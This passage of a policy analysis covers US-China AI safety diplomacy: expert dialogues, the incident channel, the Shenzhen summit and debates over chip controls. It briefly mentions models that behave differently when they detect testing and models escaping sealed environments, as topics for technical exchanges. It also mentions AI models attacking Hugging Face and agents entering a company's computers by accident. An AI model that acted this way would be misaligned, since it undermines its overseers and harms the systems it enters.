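| The essays published since 2024 changed American policy | Weak, since the main policies were older and Trump later loosened them |
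| The controls led China to retaliate and to push harder for its own chips | Strong for the first retaliation, fairly strong for the chips |
| The controls made China race to AGI | Very weak, and the H200 case points the other way |
| The essays changed Chinese policy directly | Very weak, with no known citation, no concentration of chips and no awakening in mid-2026 |

The conclusion about the direct route is the least certain, because it rests mostly on a lack of evidence. If an adviser had summarised *Situational Awareness* for the Politburo in a private briefing, the public record might look the same as it does now. But if the briefing had led to a crash programme, there would eventually be signs of it in the movement of chips, and so far there have been none.

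## What does this reception mean for talks on reducing AI risk?

Beijing has joined talks on AI despite Chinese suspicion of American safety arguments. Within two weeks of the *Global Times* attack on Amodei's essay, the two governments agreed to discuss AI regularly and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. But neither has agreed to slow down, let inspectors in or give up anything else of value. The suspicion will probably matter more if the talks ever turn to such concessions.

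Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. Most of the detailed discussion of AI risk between China and the United States so far has been on Track 2.

### What the experts discuss

In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and a leading figure in China's AI safety association, recalls Henry Kissinger asking her at a 2019 discussion in Beijing what the Chinese thought about AI safety. She replied that if China and the United States worked together with everyone else, people should be able to keep AI under control, but if they used advanced AI against each other, the machines were more likely to win. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* six years later, was also there. He had therefore encountered Chinese concern about loss of control long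 before Chinese journalists summarised his work.

The meetings have continued since. By mid-2026 the American R. David Edelman had spent seven years in one Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) says such meetings cover loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks, the meaning of terms, and confidence-building measures (small steps that make a rival's behaviour less alarming). AGI has also come up, as one of the themes of Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of papers connected with these dialogues.

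Xiao has found that many experts on both sides share similar concerns, whatever their politics. She is well placed to know, but her finding may not hold for experts in general, because those who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to spend a week discussing it with foreigners.

Experts who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. On a panel in Paris in February 2025, Yoshua Bengio told Fu that bad actors could misuse open-source AI. By her account, he also accepted that openness makes faults easier to find, and she grants that openness carries risks. Fu also counts "geopolitical interference" as a separate safety problem, alongside the risks of today's applications and of future AI, and complains that the United States has consistently tried to block China's technology. So even a Chinese participant who takes loss of control seriously links the subject to chip controls.

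Bernie Sanders's panel on 29 April 2026 was more of a public event than a negotiation. Xue Lan and Yi Zeng joined the Capitol Hill discussion by video, alongside two US-based researchers, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. A writer for the website China-US Focus thought the discussion was sound and based on evidence. AI Frontiers reported that several Chinese sites carried a prominent commentary on the panel, which stressed Sanders's fears for human survival and his idea of a treaty. No treaty talks followed, which is unsurprising because a single senator can't open them.

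### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, by the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao (2026), describes the meeting as a cautious but meaningful step. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a less favorable account, in which the Americans brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted U.S. export controls lifted.

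Later that year the United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Trump administration at first showed little enthusiasm for reviving the talks and mostly argued with Beijing about chips. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. Diplomacy picked up in 2026.

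| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A decision to start official talks, with nothing signed |
| September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York | An American proposal for alerts about incidents |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
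| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Agreement that some guardrails are needed |

Before the Washington summit, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May meeting had not got any of the licensed American chips moving to China either. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the New York session took place within trade consultations. Trade negotiators have authority, but they are also negotiating over tariffs and chips.

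The public signals were contradictory. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Late the next day, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026).

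CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit, saying the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

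Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have still compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In early November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, and it is unclear whether one took place apart from the leaders' meeting that month.

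### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not define it. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted Trump in December as speaking of "joint guardrails", again without details. In the Chinese account she cites, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", almost exactly what Xi had said in Washington two months before.

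Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese phrase about human control is so broad that it could cover this agreement or almost any other.

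Even Bessent's wording varied within the same interview, from any military decision to "major military actions" to launching a "major military operation". A rule about any decision would affect a drone choosing its target, whereas a rule about launching major operations might not. He also didn't say what counts as a person being involved. An officer who approves a list of targets in the morning is involved in what the drones do all day. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the rule would work.

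In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The 2026 agreement, if Bessent described it correctly, covers far more weapons, but so far the only source for it is one American official.

### The United Nations, and Russia's absence

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. China's representative, Jia Guide, presented his country as a pioneer in helping others build up their AI, and hoped everyone would help close the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. These remarks, which Chen relayed from Xinhua, concern access to AI, not the danger of losing control of it. They are presumably a small part of what Chinese diplomats said in Geneva, but they fit the way Beijing presents itself to developing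 countries.

Others outside China also suspect that safety is an excuse for withholding technology. At the Security Council on 23 September, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, the AI organisation that Xi launched in July. A binding agreement would probably be hard to reach at the UN in any case, because Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

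Russia is not part of the bilateral dialogue between Washington and Beijing, and the Track 2 meetings that Xiao and Edelman describe are between Chinese and American experts. Russia has a permanent seat on the Security Council and, like any UN member, could attend the Geneva session, but there is little public evidence of what its diplomats said about AI in either place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) summarised Bessent's description of the bilateral talks and did not mention a role for Russia.

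Russia's absence from talks matters little for a slowdown in frontier AI development, since Russian companies aren't at the frontier. It matters more for military AI, because American and Chinese generals would find a promise to keep people in charge of major military operations less attractive if Russia, a third nuclear power, hadn't made it. Russian arms control specialists, such as those at PIR Center, would also have relevant experience.

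### Can negotiators skip the basics?

Duff concludes from his study of Chinese coverage that people in both official and unofficial talks can assume considerable familiarity with Western ideas about advanced AI, "at least among tech-literate participants", and so can move faster to concrete measures.

For Track 2 he is mostly right, though the scientists' own work deserves as much credit as the essays. People who have discussed loss of control with Americans for years don't need an introduction to it. When Matt Sheehan suggested topics for technical exchanges at a Brookings event in October, he went straight to hard problems: how to test for loss of control, how to examine a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and how to build a sealed environment that a model can't escape.

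The qualification about tech-literate participants is important, however. The people China sent to Geneva were not the sort who read AI Era. In 2026 the talks were led by Bessent, a former hedge-fund manager, and He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations. Either may know the threat models well, but the size of AI Era's readership is not evidence that they do.

Someone who knows the Western arguments may still reject them, or accept them and have no power to act on them. Xue Lan knows them and accepts the main one. He advises the State Council, and *People's Daily* interviewed him on AI risks and China's responsibilities at the end of July, as Pekingnology reported. But he doesn't negotiate for China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) argues that people like him have far less institutional influence than the security ministry, the internet regulator and the economic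 planners. The first two want control over information, the planners want AI adopted quickly, and public military doctrine shows little sign that anyone wants restraint. SCSP is a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology, so it has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing, but its description matches what the Chinese state has put effort into.

In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an official dialogue matters even if it seems to have little substance, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. By that standard, September's agreement was worth having regardless of what the leaders meant by it.

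Americans may need the basics as much as the Chinese do. Trump has said that the scenarios critics warn about will not happen. A negotiator can also know the Western arguments well and still draw the wrong lesson for safety talks. According to Sheehan, Bessent expects that a China with superintelligence could keep America permanently subservient. Someone who believes this understands the idea of a decisive advantage, but has less reason to slow down.

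### Should safety requests come with chip controls?

Amodei asked for a slowdown and for measures against China in the same essay, and his Chinese critics concluded that the second request was the reason for the first. Some people therefore think that anyone who wants China's help with safety should leave chips out of the discussion. Sun has warned that dialogue becomes hard once people interpret safety in geopolitical terms. Xiao similarly argues that if each side treats every advance in AI as the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when both need it most.

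Part of the complaint is about language. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter from a freelance policy adviser, says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called the country "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but admits that this research studied the public, not leaders.

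The opposite view is that a lead allows whoever holds it to be cautious. Aschenbrenner wrote in *the free world must prevail* that every month of lead would matter for safety, and that the greatest risks would come in a close race. Amodei agrees, and wrote in the same September essay that pacing the whole world's AI "will require cooperation with China". Supporters of this view add that chips give Washington something to bargain with, and that it would have less to offer if it gave up its controls before talks began.

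"Separating" safety from chips can mean that an author doesn't make both requests in the same text, or that a negotiator refuses to trade one for the other. The Carnegie Endowment wants the second kind, and rejects any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. That protects the controls, so it would hardly satisfy Xiao or Fu. But it would also mean that Washington couldn't present a chip ban as punishment for Chinese carelessness.

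Beijing also links AI safety to chip controls. Its delegation went to Geneva hoping to get the controls lifted, and Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If Amodei's linking of safety and chips is grounds for suspicion, an American may reasonably wonder whether China talks about safety in order to get chips.

Chip controls evidently don't stop China from talking, though autumn 2026 is only a rough test. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and the two agreed on the need for guardrails. In September, Beijing had also agreed to a dialogue within weeks of an American accusation of "malicious" distillation.

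They also produced no visible results. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, as SCSP points out, and China gave up almost nothing in the autumn agreements. The threat to withhold chips may also be losing force as Chinese companies become less keen to buy them. Bessent said they had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy with a licence, because they are trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind, and chips better than the H200 would presumably still tempt them.

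The sequence of events must also look odd from Beijing. In September Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown and a crackdown on China's remote use of data centres abroad. By late November Washington had acted against the remote use but rejected the slowdown. His essay may have had nothing to do with that decision, but a Chinese official who had predicted that only the measures against China would survive could feel vindicated.

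On balance, the case for separation is stronger for negotiators than for authors. An author who believes in chip controls but keeps quiet about them to please Chinese readers will look worse when they find out, as they will from his other published writing. Softer adjectives would probably achieve little. Amodei's January essay was ruder about the Communist Party than his September one but had a much milder reception. An author can usefully give each request its own reason. If chip controls are meant to weaken the Chinese military, he can argue for them on those grounds, and if a safety rule would be worth having even if China were level with the United States, he can say so.

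The argument that AI development can slow only once a lead over China is secure has another weakness, because companies can apparently slow down sooner. Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. This suggests that the first steps needn't wait for a secure lead, though short pauses don't prove that companies could manage long ones.

### What negotiators have tried

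Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have so far started with the last step, agreeing on a form of alert system before they have any promises to check.

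Several people recommend starting talks with dangers that both governments already name. Thorbecke argued for this in The Straits Times after reading Chen Yixin's essay, and Xiao and Edelman both pick out cyberattacks and biology. Biology looks easier, because neither government gains if a small group can make a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Both governments fear cyberattacks, but their spies also carry them out, and Bessent defends the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. But Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company in the summer, the safeguards in closed American models stopped his staff from using those models for defence, so they used an open Chinese one instead.

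Chen's first worry, hostile rumours that stir up unrest, is a poor place to start talks, because an American government could hardly promise to help suppress criticism of the Communist Party. The subjects that *Qiushi* proposed in November, such as disaster relief, would be easy to agree on, but agreement on them would do little about dangerous AI. By early December, the official talks had produced no joint measure on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

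Negotiators have begun work on common terms, but the two governments' announcements use different names for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry, in China Daily's English report, used "AI" when it announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for "AI incidents". Trump's term also applies the essays' word "superintelligence" to every chatbot, so an official who hears about a channel for superintelligence incidents might think that one of the countries has a superintelligence. Experts in Track 2 talks already work on terminology. They could help more by settling what counts as an incident, or whether *anquan* means safety or security in a given sentence, than by choosing a name for the whole field.

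Scientists have been conveying concerns about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and they kept meeting when the governments weren't speaking. In May, Xiao asked for better communication about major AI incidents, four months before the two governments agreed to a channel for that. Officials may have got the idea from the experts, though it is an obvious one and others had it too. Scientists can't commit their governments, and Chinese scientists risk looking like advocates for a foreign cause if Washington ties chip controls to AI safety. Scientists are most useful on problems that have a technical answer. Sheehan argues that exchanges about testing could improve both countries' safety practices without any promise of mutual restraint, and hopes for an outcome "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

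The remaining proposal is to make promises checkable, so that motives matter less. If inspectors can see that a company has stopped a training run, its director's sincerity makes no difference to Beijing. This would answer the cover reading better than any assurance could, but it is the proposal governments have tried least. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the October event whether arms control was a suitable model for now, and answered "no". He said the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would begin with standards and guidelines. Li Yuhua's objection that the inspectors' rules would probably start from American practice also applies. An outsider would find it very hard to check whether a human still has a role in military decisions, because a software change could remove that role overnight without changing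 how the weapon looks.

Chan suggests a more modest start, "selective sharing", in which each side would tell the other a little about incidents that worry it, beginning with cases that are already public. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural first case. Xiao fears that as AI becomes more autonomous, governments will struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack. If a swarm of American agents entered a Chinese company's computers by accident, a message from Washington saying so would help only if officials in Beijing believed it. They would have more reason to believe it if earlier messages had matched what they could find out for themselves.
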